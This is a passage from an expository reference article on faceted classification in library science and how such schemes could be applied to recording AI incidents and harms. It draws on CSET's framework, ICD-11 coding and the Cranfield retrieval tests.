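Then the classifier fixes the citation order, the order in which facets combine. Foskett imagined a set of articles that mentioned every facet and asked where readers would most want to find them together. He decided that workers should come first, because their health is the point of the subject. But most articles are about ordinary workers, and he didn't want to add a code for them each time, so he listed only special classes, such as women, the young, the old, amputees and the blind, and put them in one facet with the industries. Hazards came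 next, followed by injuries and diseases, prevention, and administration.

This saved space, but it treated the able-bodied adult man as the default worker, who needs no label. It also put two principles of division in one facet, so an article about blind coal miners needs two values from that facet.

The filing order is the sequence of the sections on the shelf, and in both the Colon and Bliss schemes it is the reverse of the citation order. For example, the Bliss scheme cites language before period in literature, so a book on French medieval literature goes in the French section. If that section came first on the shelf, readers would pass this book before they reached any on medieval literature as a whole. Reversing the sections puts the general books first. The drawback, as Hjørland points out, is that people have to remember two orders, and not all schemes follow the practice.

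Notation gives each category a code, so anyone can put the items in order without understanding them. Foskett used a capital letter for each facet and small letters for its terms. The lighting of underground roadways in coal mines is coded Bec Cb Epd, where B marks the industry, C the hazard and E the prevention. Bliss codes are shorter and harder to take apart. Primary schools are JM and the curriculum is JK, so the primary school curriculum is JMK. ISKO reports that software can't easily interpret such codes, which caused problems for the digital version.

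Finally, an alphabetical index helps readers who start with a facet that comes late in the citation order. Foskett's index has entries for the coal mine article under lighting, roadways, mines and coal. Someone who looks up "lighting" finds an entry for roadways in coal mines, with the code.

### Forty terms, 32,768 combinations

The reward for this work is the kind of multiplication that turned the MIT repository's 32 values into 621 possible descriptions. Suppose a scheme has five facets with eight values each, so its makers have to define 5 × 8 = 40 terms. If every description takes exactly one value from each facet, the number of possible descriptions is

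8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 8⁵ = 32,768.

Adding a ninth value to one facet means defining one more term, and it creates another 8⁴ = 4,096 descriptions.

The total depends heavily on the rules for combining terms. If classifiers can leave facets blank, each facet has nine options, and there are 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 descriptions, not counting the one that is entirely blank. If they can choose as many terms as they like from each facet, each of the 40 terms is either included or left out, so there are 2⁴⁰ descriptions, or about 1.1 trillion.

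Many of these combinations are meaningless. A scheme like Foskett's can express frostbite from a blast furnace. Hudon cites Frické's requirement that facets be independent, so that choosing a value in one never restricts the choice in another. This rule covers only what the scheme allows, and in reality a hazard limits which injuries are possible. If each of eight hazards could cause only two of the eight injuries, three quarters of the 32,768 descriptions would be impossible, leaving 8,192.

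Impossible combinations of terms do little harm because nobody has to list them, and a combination that nobody needs now may be useful later. Foskett's scheme for containers included "paper" as a material and "drawing", a way of shaping metal, as an operation. When manufacturers began making drawn paperboard containers a few years later, the scheme's existing terms were enough to describe them. A material missing from the list would still have needed a new term.

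Even so, 32,768 descriptions may not draw all the distinctions that people want, because combining two values records that both are present but not how they are related. Foskett noticed that lacquering tinplate, lacquered tinplate and lacquers for tinplate are three different subjects, though all three combine lacquer and tinplate. The Bliss editors had to distinguish Japanese music from music in Japan.

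### What citation order gathers and scatters

A library might have four reports on press guards, winch guards, training for press operators and training for winch operators. Foskett's order puts the hazard before the prevention. The table compares how the reports would be shelved in his order and in the reverse order.

| Hazard first | Prevention first |
|---|---|
| Presses: guards | Guards: presses |
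| Presses: training | Guards: winches |
| Winches: guards | Training: presses |
| Winches: training | Training: winches |

If the reports are sorted by hazard first, an engineer in charge of presses finds both relevant reports side by side, but a company that makes guards has to look in two places. Sorting by prevention first reverses this, so no single order can suit both.

The scattering gets much worse with more facets. Suppose the library has one report for every combination in the scheme with five facets of eight values. All the reports that share a value in the first facet of the citation order stand in a single block. Reports that share a value in the second facet are spread over 8 places, and this rises to 64 places for the third facet, 512 for the fourth and 4,096 for the fifth.

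Five facets can go in 120 orders, and librarians have proposed several principles for choosing one. Ranganathan put the most concrete category first, though Foskett wondered in what sense frostbite was less concrete than static electricity. Ranganathan also reasoned that a thing should come before whatever depends on it, so a wall comes before the mural painted on it. Mills preferred to begin with the end product, which gives evaporated milk, then milk, then evaporation. Foskett observed that the principles justified more or less the same order, and suspected that people were finding reasons for a sequence they had already chosen by instinct.

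Ranganathan conjectured that most people's minds arrange facets in the same order, whatever their mother tongue. Satija says there is no empirical evidence for this. The most helpful order can change within a few years. Foskett thought that articles on lacquers for electrolytic tinplate belonged with the tinplate when the material was new, but with the lacquers once it was in common use. Hjørland criticizes facet theorists for talking about a "helpful order" without suggesting how to find out which order helps a particular group of people.

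Computers remove most of the difficulty. *Rigorous facet analysis as the basis for constructing knowledge organization systems* (Will, 2013) connects citation order with schemes that combine concepts in advance, as a shelf classification does. In a database, as in the online shirt shop, searchers can combine the concepts themselves, so the engineer can filter the four reports by presses and the company can filter them by guards.

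Hjørland notes that order still matters wherever the results appear as a list. Whoever writes an annual report on accidents has to decide whether to organize the chapters by machine or by injury, and readers of the printed version can't rearrange them.

Filtering can also lose information that a citation order preserves. Suppose a report covers burns among welders and deafness among miners. If its record only lists those four values, the report will turn up when someone filters for burns among miners, which it doesn't discuss. Two separate strings, "welders: burns" and "miners: deafness", would prevent the mistake. A database can store such pairs too, but only if its designers provide for them. The record of an AI incident that harms two groups in different ways also needs to pair each group with its harm.

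### Vickery's reservations

Advocates of facets have seldom written about the method's weaknesses. In 1955 the Classification Research Group declared that faceted classification should be the basis of all information retrieval, and Mills was nearly as confident half a century later. Vickery was an exception. Hjørland credits him with a list of the method's disadvantages, published in 1966. Its general conclusion was that faceted schemes have an intermediate degree of structure, so they constrain people more than an index of ordinary words does and offer fewer ways to search than more highly structured codes. Vickery claimed only that improved faceted schemes were "no less efficient in retrieval" than other systems.

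Hjørland thinks Vickery may not have foreseen how powerful filtering by facets would become. That is a fair reply to the point about searching, but a weaker one to the point about constraints, because someone still has to choose the facets, define their values and apply them to every record.

The Bliss scheme shows how much work this can be. In 1969 its editors expected to finish in three years, but the first volumes did not appear until 1977, and the plan grew to 27 volumes. Classifiers found some of the rules for building codes confusing. Later volumes therefore print many compound categories ready-made, partly as guidance and partly to get familiar words into the index. For example, the editors list arthritis even though a classifier could build its code by combining "joints" and "inflammation".

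## What would a faceted scheme of AI harms look like?

Several schemes for recording AI incidents are already partly faceted. Coders answer separate questions about the damage, the system and the people involved, and readers can combine the answers. But some of the questions overlap, and an answer to one can restrict the answers to another, so the schemes do not meet Frické's requirement that facets be independent.

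### The CSET framework

CSET developed its AI Harm Framework while annotating about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) divides CSET's definition of AI harm into four elements: the entity that suffers, the actual or possible harm, the AI system, and the direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

The last two of these determine which cases are admitted. They can't serve as facets, because every admitted case has an AI system and a direct link, so neither can be used to sort the cases. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but Hoffmann and Frase exclude the crash because the AI played no part in it. They include the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, because the car's model struggled to classify jaywalkers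 as pedestrians.

Whether the harm occurred is a proper facet, at least in principle, because the distinction could apply to any kind of harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue", because the same failure could hurt someone next time.

The division into tangible and intangible harm is the top level of a tree rather than another facet, because the category of harm already determines it. Financial loss is always tangible, and a breach of privacy is always intangible. The division is still useful, because CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Whether the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress is more a matter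 of opinion than whether someone broke an arm.

Some categories lower in the tree overlap, such as discrimination and civil rights violations, since discrimination can also violate civil rights. The categories also mix things that do damage, such as "detrimental content", with the damage itself, such as "financial loss". Hoffmann and Frase let one incident have several harms, which makes the overlaps less of a problem. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. The families' debts were a financial loss, and the greater suspicion of people with a second nationality was differential treatment.

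CSET then adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, and the facets became less independent. For tangible harms, coders separate those that occurred from those that might occur. They don't do this for intangible harms, because the reports seldom have enough detail. The definition of the entity also depends on the kind of harm. A tangible harm has to affect someone "potentially identifiable", but an intangible one can affect any group that coders can characterize, such as people of one race. These rules are a sensible response to poor evidence, but any comparison of the two kinds of harm partly reflects the different standards for including them. For example, if AI cost a profession some of its income, the loss could be excluded because nobody can tell which members lost work to AI, while offensive AI-generated content about the same profession could be included.

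### Goals, Methods, and Failures

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy is closer to a faceted scheme. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor use separate flat lists for goals, methods and failures. In their worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They list translation as the goal, a neural network among the methods, and limited training data among the failures.

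The three lists answer different questions, and the rules allow an annotator to combine any goal with any method and any failure. In practice, annotators infer some answers from others because news reports rarely describe the technology. They start with the goal, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and use those to work out the likely methods and then the likely failures. For the Facebook case, they could consult earlier mistranslations by Google Translate and a Chinese app.

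Assuming that a new case resembles old ones is reasonable for diagnosing one incident but risky for statistics. If someone later finds that most translation incidents come from limited training data, part of that pattern may exist only because annotators made this assumption.

As a partial safeguard, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". Using only the known labels would be more cautious, but it would discard 51% of the labels on the first 41 incidents. Those incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failures. If a chart showed the share of incidents with each failure, the shares would therefore add up to 378%.

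The AI Incident Database hosts this taxonomy beside CSET's, so readers could combine the two to study which technical failures injure people. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, agree that several taxonomies can be useful together, but they found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. Such a study could therefore include only the incidents classified under both taxonomies.

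### A codebook for 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues published a much fuller scheme in November 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* examines whether companies tell investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, code them all with one codebook.

For each incident, the model identified who supplied the system, who used it, who was harmed, what kinds of damage occurred, and which MIT subdomain fitted best. It also recorded whether the harm came from the system's own behaviour, from people's use of it, or from its effects on wider systems such as the labour market. Other questions covered misuse, human control, the start date, what the system did, and which of 47 areas of life it was used in.

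The model recorded every kind of damage, but only the type of victim most directly harmed and only one MIT subdomain. For the cloned voice, it would record the father's lost money and his distress but leave out his daughter. The subdomain question also overlaps with the question about misuse, because the first tie-breaking rule assigns any deliberate harm to the malicious actors domain.

Even so, the separate facets helped the team test an explanation. They had company filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents, and in half of these cases the company had never disclosed that type of risk. That share was 41% when the victims were individuals or organizations, 53% for groups and 78% for society as a whole. Perhaps companies leave out harms to society because no particular person can sue over them. Or perhaps they leave out certain types of risk that happen to affect society more often.

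Because the records give both the victim and the type of risk for each incident, Allmendinger and colleagues could examine each type separately. The undisclosed share stayed near 100%, whoever the victim was, for three types: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information environment, and the concentration of power. This suggests that the type of risk matters in its own right. They could not have checked this with a tree that filed each incident only by victim or only by type.

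### A small scheme, for illustration

Library scholars have applied facet analysis to AI before. Shiri, in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, used it to build a 13-facet taxonomy of what people should learn about AI. In a study closer to the subject of harms, Li and colleagues sorted 499 incidents involving generative AI by the type of harm, how it happened and who experienced it, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025).

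The scheme below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody uses it. It has six facets, including versions of Li's three.

| Facet | Values | Rule for several values |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of damage | Death or injury; distress or lost reputation; lost money or property; lost work or opportunity; lost privacy or control of one's likeness; lost liberty or unequal treatment; damage to institutions or public information; damage to nature | One per harm |
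| Who or what suffers it | Individuals; a group with a shared trait or job; an organization; the general public; nature | One per harm |
| Scale | Few people, one occasion; few people, over time; many people, one occasion; many people, over time | One per harm |
| What the AI system did | Made content; recognized something; scored or predicted; recommended or ranked; took actions | Every value that contributed |
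| Human role and intent | A user meant to do damage; a user had another aim but could foresee the damage; a user made a mistake; a developer made a mistake; nobody directed what the system did | One per incident, the most deliberate that the evidence supports |
| Setting | Private life; work; health care; education; business and finance; government and law; transport; media and online platforms | One, or two if the incident plainly spans both |

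The most important rule is that each incident has one record, with a separate line for each harm. Each line pairs a kind of damage with whoever suffered it, which prevents false matches like the one between the miners and the welders' burns. The 35 values allow 32,000 descriptions of a single harm, even with one value per facet.

The scheme breaks some of the rules for making facets. "Human role and intent" uses two principles, who acted and what they wanted. "Scale" also uses two, the number of people and the length of time, so its four values are ready-made compounds like those in an enumerative scheme. This is tolerable with two bands of each (here "many" means at least 100 people), but five bands of each would need 25 values. A larger scheme should split both facets, as the MIT team did with cause and intent. A working scheme would also need an "Other" value in most of the lists.

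### Coding a scam and a lost profession

The first test case is the $15,000 voice-cloning scam. The second is a hypothetical one in which translation agencies in one country switch to AI over three years, and 1,000 translators lose most of their work.

| | Cloned voice | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| First harm | Father: lost money or property; individuals; few people, one occasion | Translators: lost work or opportunity; a group; many people, over time |
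| Second harm | Father: distress or lost reputation; individuals; few people, one occasion | |
| Third harm | Daughter: lost privacy or control of one's likeness; individuals; few people, one occasion | |
| What the AI system did | Made content | Made content |
| Human role and intent | A user meant to do damage | A user had another aim but could foresee the damage |
| Setting | Private life | Work |

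An official can now find every case in which people lost money, whether through fraud, a trading error or a faulty benefits decision. The MIT repository has no field for this. A privacy regulator can find the daughter's case, and someone who studies AI-generated content can find both cases. Users can also compare which groups suffer which kinds of damage. *AI Harmonics* (2025) proposes a risk assessment that uses this comparison, calculating how often each group of stakeholders appears among the incidents in each category of harm.

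The scam is mostly easy to code, but the scheme records intent only once per incident, which makes all the harms look equally deliberate. The fraudster wanted the money, and the father's distress was at most a means of getting it. The setting is also debatable. The father may have paid through a bank, but the story doesn't include that detail, so a coder who sticks to the facts will enter only "private life". A banking regulator who filters by "business and finance" will then miss the case.

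The translators' case is harder to record. There is no single event, so a coder could create one record for the profession, one for each agency, or one for each of the 1,000 translators. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode as one incident. By that rule, the loss of 1,000 livelihoods adds one incident to the total, the same as one phone call, and only the scale facet records the difference.

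It may also be unclear whether AI caused the loss. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. If an agency dismissed a translator and gave her work to a model, her loss would count. Another translator might stop getting enquiries and have no way to tell whether the cause was AI, cheaper rivals or a recession. The illustrative scheme cannot record this doubt. Marking each line of harm as "known" or "potential", a distinction borrowed from Pittaras and McGregor, would help.

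The intent is easy to code only because the scheme has a value for people who do damage while pursuing another aim. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, has just two values for intent, intentional and unintentional. The agencies switched to AI on purpose, but they did it to save money, not to ruin translators, so either value would be partly wrong. A coder would still have to choose one, because the dataset gives each incident a single combination of entity, intent and timing.

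Finally, the scheme needs a rule for how far to trace a harm's consequences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls mass unemployment a first-order effect of AI, and the political instability that might follow a second-order one. If coders traced every consequence, the translators' record could grow to include divorces, lost tax revenue and a changed election result. Recording only first-order effects keeps it manageable but may leave out the worst ones.

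### Empty fields

A coder who doesn't know a fact has to guess or leave a gap. Allmendinger and colleagues told their model to enter "unknown" or "unclear" whenever it couldn't support an answer with a quotation from the sources. This is a good rule, but the gaps add up quickly. Suppose coders can fill in each of the six facets for 80% of incidents, and gaps in one facet are independent of gaps in the others. A question that uses two facets can draw on 64% of the records (0.8²), and only about 26% of the records (0.8⁶) will have all six facets filled in.

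Gaps in real incident records are unlikely to be random. Hoffmann and Frase note that developers rarely publish how they built their systems, so incident reports often lack technical details. A scheme with many technical facets would have most of its gaps in those facets, and the complete records would come disproportionately from companies that publish more or that investigators have examined closely.

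An empty field can also mean that the facet doesn't apply. If an AI system causes a chemical spill that kills fish, none of the values for scale fit, because they all count people. Chin writes "variable" where a dimension isn't specifically relevant to a risk. Coders need separate marks for "unknown" and "does not apply" so that people can tell which records are worth checking again.

The fish example shows another dependence between facets. "Damage to nature" is a kind of damage, and nature is also one of the possible victims, so the two values will nearly always appear together. An analyst who found this correlation would learn only about the scheme. Deleting "damage to nature" from the first list would remove the repetition, but the spill would then be recorded with a victim and no damage. Keeping the repetition is probably better, as long as nobody treats the correlation as a finding.

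### Counting and publishing

If 100 fraudsters each carry out a scam like the one against the father, the database will contain 100 incidents, 200 victims and 300 harms. All three numbers are correct, but a newspaper that compares one agency's 300 harms with another's 100 incidents will draw the wrong conclusion.

Allmendinger and colleagues faced a similar problem when they reported results by company. They counted half an incident for each company if two had deployed the system, so the total stayed correct. The drawback is that a company's score can fall because a journalist discovered that a second company was involved, even though the first did nothing differently.

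Anyone who publishes a table also has to choose a default grouping, which is the old problem of citation order. In the illustrative scheme, coders could mark the main harm in each record, and the annual report could group incidents by that harm. The scams would go under lost money and the translators under lost work. The daughters would be missing from the main table, as they are from the MIT repository, but anyone who searched the database for them could still find them.

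Grouping by setting would suit regulators better, since a transport regulator and a health regulator could each find its cases in one chapter. But it would scatter cases of lost money over up to eight chapters. A website can offer both arrangements, but most people will probably quote whichever one it shows first.

### A tree of diseases with facets attached

The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* combines a tree with optional facets. In its eleventh revision, ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, the tree consists of "stem codes" for diseases, injuries and their causes. The facets are "extension codes", which add detail to a stem code and cannot be used alone (Drösler, Weber and Chute, 2021, *ICD-11 extension codes support detailed clinical abstraction and comprehensive classification*).

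*Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11* (Mabon, Steinum and Chute, 2022) gives the full code for a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks a hip as NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266. A slash joins two stem codes, and an ampersand attaches an extension.

| Piece | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NC72.30 | Stem | A fracture near the top of the thigh bone |
| &XK9K | Extension | Right side |
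| &XJ5V7 | Extension | Transverse fracture |
| &XJ44E | Extension | Closed fracture |
| /PA60 | Stem | Accidental fall from less than a metre |
| &XE3WK | Extension | Rug, mat or loose carpet |
| &XE266 | Extension | Home |

A statistician counting hip fractures can read only the first code, while a safety researcher can search for rugs. The stem codes provide the default grouping that a purely faceted scheme lacks. If a patient has several conditions, an extension code can mark the main one.

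ICD-11 has a three-part model for recording harm from medical care, which resembles an AI incident record. The coder combines the harm to the patient, the medical activity that caused it, and the "mode", or how it happened. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model* divides the causes into substances, procedures, devices and everything else, and its examples of modes include a malfunction and a dropped patient.

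Categories can overlap in the mixed design too, because the tree contains some ready-made compounds and a coder can sometimes describe one disease in two ways. ICD-11's software catches many of these cases. If someone combines an unspecified forearm fracture with the shaft of the ulna, the software substitutes the ready-made code for that fracture. But Mabon and colleagues found that it didn't catch diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A coder could use the ready-made code or combine unspecified retinopathy with diabetes, so anyone who counted only the ready-made code would miss some patients. An AI scheme would have the same problem if it had a ready-made category for voice-cloning fraud as well as separate values for fraud and cloned voices.

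Recording the extra detail also takes work. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD-11 and diabetes*, report that in a West China trial 41% of codes needed combining and some cases needed up to eight codes. A better scheme also cannot supply facts that nobody wrote down. In a German study, *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision*, nearly 46% of the stem codes used were for unspecified forms of a condition.

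The best evidence on coding errors comes from a Chinese pilot reported in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study analysed exam answers from 58 hospital coders after two days of training. The coders got the main stem code right 92.2% of the time and the complete code right 82.9%. About two thirds of the mistakes in combining codes were omissions. One question, about hearing loss from an antibiotic, was the only one that required all three parts of a medical harm, and only 51.7% of the answers to it were correct.

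These were exam questions in leading hospitals, so everyday accuracy may differ. Still, the results show an advantage of the mixed design, because a coder who forgets an extension has usually still recorded the disease. A scheme for AI harms could use the kind of damage as the stem and make the other facets optional. A bank clerk could enter only "lost money", and an investigator could add the cloned voice and the fraudster's intent later.

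The choice of stem would then matter a great deal, because it is the only part that every coder fills in. With damage as the stem, police who want to count frauds would depend on coders to add the intent. Making intent a compulsory field would reduce omissions but not eliminate them. In two of the Chinese exam questions, coders had to add the underlying cause of a disease, and Zhang and colleagues found that 10% and 16% of the answers left it out.

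## Do faceted schemes work better in practice?

A classification scheme works in practice if people can find things with it and different people apply it the same way. Librarians have tested schemes for both since the mid-twentieth century, and faceted schemes have done less well than their advocates expected. There is much less evidence about schemes for classifying AI harms, and most of it concerns consistency.

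### Four indexes to the same 18,000 papers

After the Second World War, governments released huge numbers of technical reports, and librarians quarrelled over how to index them. Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, thought the rival systems needed an independent test. He recalls in *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (1991) that the US National Science Foundation gave him $28,000 for the test.

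From 1957, three indexers described 18,000 aeronautics papers using four systems:

- a faceted classification made for the project
- the Universal Decimal Classification (UDC), a more detailed relative of Dewey's scheme
- an alphabetical index of subject headings
- Uniterm, which indexed papers by single words and left searchers to combine them.

Uniterm's inventor, Mortimer Taube, had noticed that some 40,000 headings in a large card catalogue were combinations of only about 7,000 words.

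People at 58 organizations supplied 1,200 questions, each based on one paper in the collection. A search succeeded if it found that paper. The National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967) gives the overall success rates.

| System | Searches that found the paper |
|---|---|
| Faceted classification | 73.8% |
| Universal Decimal Classification | 75.6% |
| Alphabetical subject headings | 81.5% |
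| Uniterm (single words) | 82% |

The faceted classification came last, though Cleverdon's main conclusion was that the choice of system hardly mattered. His team examined the failed searches and blamed most of them on human error in indexing, searching or preparing the cards. Only one failure in 20 had anything to do with the system. Spending more than four minutes indexing a paper didn't improve the results.

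The choice of system probably did make some difference. If the rates cover all 1,200 questions, the faceted catalogue missed about 314 papers and Uniterm missed about 216, a difference of 98. One in 20 of the failures across all four systems comes to about 52. Even if all of those occurred in the faceted catalogue, they would explain only about half of the difference. The faceted catalogue therefore probably made some of the "human errors" more likely.

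The main cause of the faceted catalogue's failures was probably its chain index, the alphabetical index that led searchers into the catalogue. Like Foskett's index to occupational safety, it sent people to the one place that the citation order gave each topic. The National Bureau of Standards reports that most of the failures due to the faceted system involved this index. In a supplementary test, the team filed several entries for each topic, and the faceted catalogue's success rate rose to 83%, according to figures from Vickery that Hjørland reproduces. That is slightly better than Uniterm's rate, and Vickery based his modest claim that improved faceted schemes were as efficient as other systems partly on this result. However, the UDC also relied on a fixed order, so extra entries might have helped it too.

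The ranking may simply reflect that the two better systems, Uniterm and the alphabetical headings, let people look up words directly, while the two worse ones made them go through codes. Uniterm and the faceted scheme both built subjects out of simple concepts, but Uniterm had no facets or citation order. Its better result might suggest that combining concepts works well without a fixed order, but the alphabetical headings did almost as well, and many of them were ready-made compounds. An AI harm database with a search box lets people look up words directly, however its makers arrange the categories.

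### Was the comparison fair?

The results annoyed supporters of all the systems. One complained that Cleverdon had used Uniterm too intelligently, because it was meant for "persons of low intellect". Don Swanson of the University of Chicago made a better objection, that the questions came from papers in the collection. A question written with a particular paper in mind may share that paper's vocabulary, which would favour systems that use the paper's own words.

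Cleverdon replied that nobody had suggested a more practical method. In an earlier test of two systems, each group searched its own index, then the groups met to decide which results were relevant. At the end of the second day, they were still arguing about what the first question meant.

In *Systems Evaluation by Comparison Testing* (1966), Richmond argued that the experiment had treated unlike systems as equals. She compared it to testing Air France against Ozark Air Lines, a regional carrier, without asking where the passengers wanted to go. She also objected that the indexers analysed each paper only once, using one of the systems, and then translated the result into the other three. A mistake in the first analysis probably passed into all four indexes. The time limits were especially hard on the faceted scheme, which wasn't designed for speed.

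Lancaster defended the common analysis in *Evaluation of Systems by Comparison Testing*. He divided indexing into two steps, deciding what a document is about and translating that decision into the terms of a scheme. He argued that if four schemes start from the same decisions and have the same list of words for searchers to look up, all four can find the same documents. The schemes can then differ only in how much irrelevant material they bring up.

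Richmond and Lancaster disagree about whether a scheme affects what the indexer notices. Lancaster is right if the scheme only records what the indexer has already decided. But a coder who has to fill in who suffered each harm may think of the daughter whose voice the fraudster cloned, while a coder who only has to fill in "type of incident" may not. Hjørland, who is generally skeptical of facet analysis, considers such reminders its strength. The Cranfield experiment could not measure this benefit because its indexers analyzed each paper only once.

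Two further tests checked the results outside the main experiment. One was at the English Electric Company, which had a working faceted catalogue. Searchers there found the right document for 161 of 186 questions. Searches failed for much the same reasons as at Cranfield, including trouble with the chain index.

The second test compared a faceted catalogue with an index of metallurgy papers at Western Reserve University in Ohio. It used the now-standard measures of recall, the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. For the most relevant papers, the faceted catalogue had a recall of 85.3% and a precision of 16.2%, against 81.4% and 7.5% for the university's index. When the testers also counted partly relevant papers, the university's index had the better recall, 75.8% against 69.5%, but its precision was still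 about half that of the faceted catalogue.

Richmond pointed out that the university's method, which broke ideas down into simpler elements of meaning, could also count as a kind of faceted classification. If so, the test shows that two schemes of the same general type can perform very differently, not that facets work better.

### Plain words did surprisingly well

Cleverdon's second experiment measured both recall and precision under tighter control. His team compared 29 ways of indexing 1,400 documents, using 279 questions. They began with single words from the documents, then added features such as synonyms, broader terms and ready-made phrases, expecting each addition to help.

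Most of the additions made the results worse. On a combined score, single words got 65.0, and the best of the 29 methods, which also matched different forms of the same word, got only 65.8. Methods that used terms from an engineering thesaurus ranked in the middle, and methods based on whole concepts ranked mostly at the bottom, the lowest scoring 44.6. Cleverdon thought these results drew less comment than the first experiment's partly because people found them unbelievable.

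None of the 29 methods was a full faceted classification, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about facets, but its results are consistent with other retrieval tests. In *Retrieval system tests 1958-1978*, Sparck Jones concludes that complex structured descriptions did not perform strikingly better than simple ones. Her chapter *The Cranfield tests* quotes Lancaster and Mills, who similarly wrote of the first experiment that the indexing system was "of less importance than has been assumed generally". Mills was nonetheless still advocating faceted classification in 2004.

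The second experiment also shows the effect of combining search terms, as people do when they filter by several facets. When a document had to match only one word of the question, the search found 95% of the relevant documents, but less than 1% of its results were relevant. When a document had to match four words, 7.6% of the results were relevant, but the search found only about 38% of the relevant documents. Someone who filters a harm database by damage, victim, setting and intent will get a shorter list with fewer irrelevant cases, but each filter can also exclude a relevant case because a coder left the field blank or chose a different value.

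### Browsing with facets

The Cranfield searchers knew what they were looking for, but people also browse. In *Faceted Metadata for Image Search and Browsing* (2003), Ka-Ping Yee, Marti Hearst and colleagues had 32 art history students explore 35,000 images of artworks using both an ordinary keyword search and a faceted interface, which let them narrow the collection by properties such as period or medium. Ninety per cent preferred the faceted interface overall, 97% said it helped them learn more about the collection, and 72% found it easier to use.

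These results are much better for facets than Cranfield's, but they measure which interface the students preferred, not whether they found more with it. The study also compared facets with keyword search rather than a well-made tree, and its facets contained hierarchies, so the students were using both kinds of structure. Still, many users of an AI harm database are more like these students than like engineers looking for a particular paper. For example, a journalist or an official who wants to know what sort of things go wrong in hospitals isn't looking for a single right answer.

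### Hjørland, Szostak and the missing tests

Hjørland complains that facet analysis rests mainly on logic and that its practitioners seldom check the results against anything. He gives the example of water. The formula H₂O looks like a faceted description because it combines simple elements, but chemists had to discover what water is made of and could not have worked it out by analysing the word. He argues that the elements of a classification should likewise come from knowledge of the subject. To test whether Ranganathan's categories suit a subject, we would need to compare them with a scheme built by another method, such as an algorithm that groups documents.

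This is a little unfair to people like Foskett, who built his facets from the titles of real articles. But Hjørland is right about the comparison. Cranfield tested finished indexes, so its results can't show whether choosing the facets differently would have produced a better index.

Szostak (2026), in *Some Reflections on the State of the Field of Knowledge Organization*, replies to a more recent criticism from Hjørland of Szostak's own scheme, the Basic Concepts Classification. The scheme lists things separately from the relations between them, and a librarian can use it to build a subject of the form "X influences Y" without first choosing a discipline. Hjørland argued that all concepts depend on theories and used the scheme's treatment of animals as an example. Fish are a problem because the animals we call fish belong to several branches of the evolutionary tree.

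Szostak concedes that fish are awkward to classify but thinks a scheme can provide an entry point for people who want to read about them. He also objects to judging dozens of lists by one that he had marked as unfinished. He mainly argues that a scheme only has to be good enough to guide people to information, and that only evidence can show whether it does.

As evidence, he cites comparisons of the Basic Concepts Classification with the UDC that he and Richard Smiraglia published in 2017, 2018 and 2022. They expressed random sets of subject headings in both schemes and found each time that the Basic Concepts Classification could describe subjects much more precisely without needing longer codes.

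"Precise" here means that the description fits the subject closely, which differs from precision in a search. The comparisons didn't test searching, and one of the two researchers had designed the winning scheme. The UDC is also an odd representative of enumerative classification, since Hjørland describes it as an early form of faceted classification. Szostak accepts that more people should carry out such tests, and he wants independent evaluations. Hjørland also wants more comparisons, but Szostak accuses him of ignoring the existing ones.

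The tests so far give little reason to expect that people will find a known item more often with a faceted scheme than with good headings or plain words. They do suggest that people like to browse with facets and that facets can describe subjects in detail. Neither benefit requires the elaborate codes and citation orders of the Colon and Bliss schemes.

### Looking for harm to workers

Searching by plain words can miss AI harms, because a news report can describe a harm to workers without using any of the words a searcher would try. Ledford (2025) ran into this problem in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* when he searched two incident databases for such cases.

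The OECD's incident monitor has a field for who was harmed. Ledford set it to "workers" for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 and got 600 incidents. The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so he downloaded all 721 of its incidents and searched the news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". These matched 126 incidents, and he judged 57 of them (45%) to be about harm to workers. "Scheduling" matched only six incidents, all relevant. "Compensation" matched 33, but 22 of those were about other things, such as payments to consumers.

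The tenfold difference between the filter and keyword counts is not a reliable measure of how much more the filter found. The databases collect incidents differently, and Ledford read the keyword matches himself but accepted the OECD's automatic labels. The "workers" value is also crude because it covers both people whose jobs AI replaces and the engineers who build AI. Still, the filter saved him from guessing search terms and discarding irrelevant cases. A tree with a branch for harm to workers could offer the same help, but a worker's injury in a warehouse would then have to go either there or under physical injury.

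### How often do two indexers agree?

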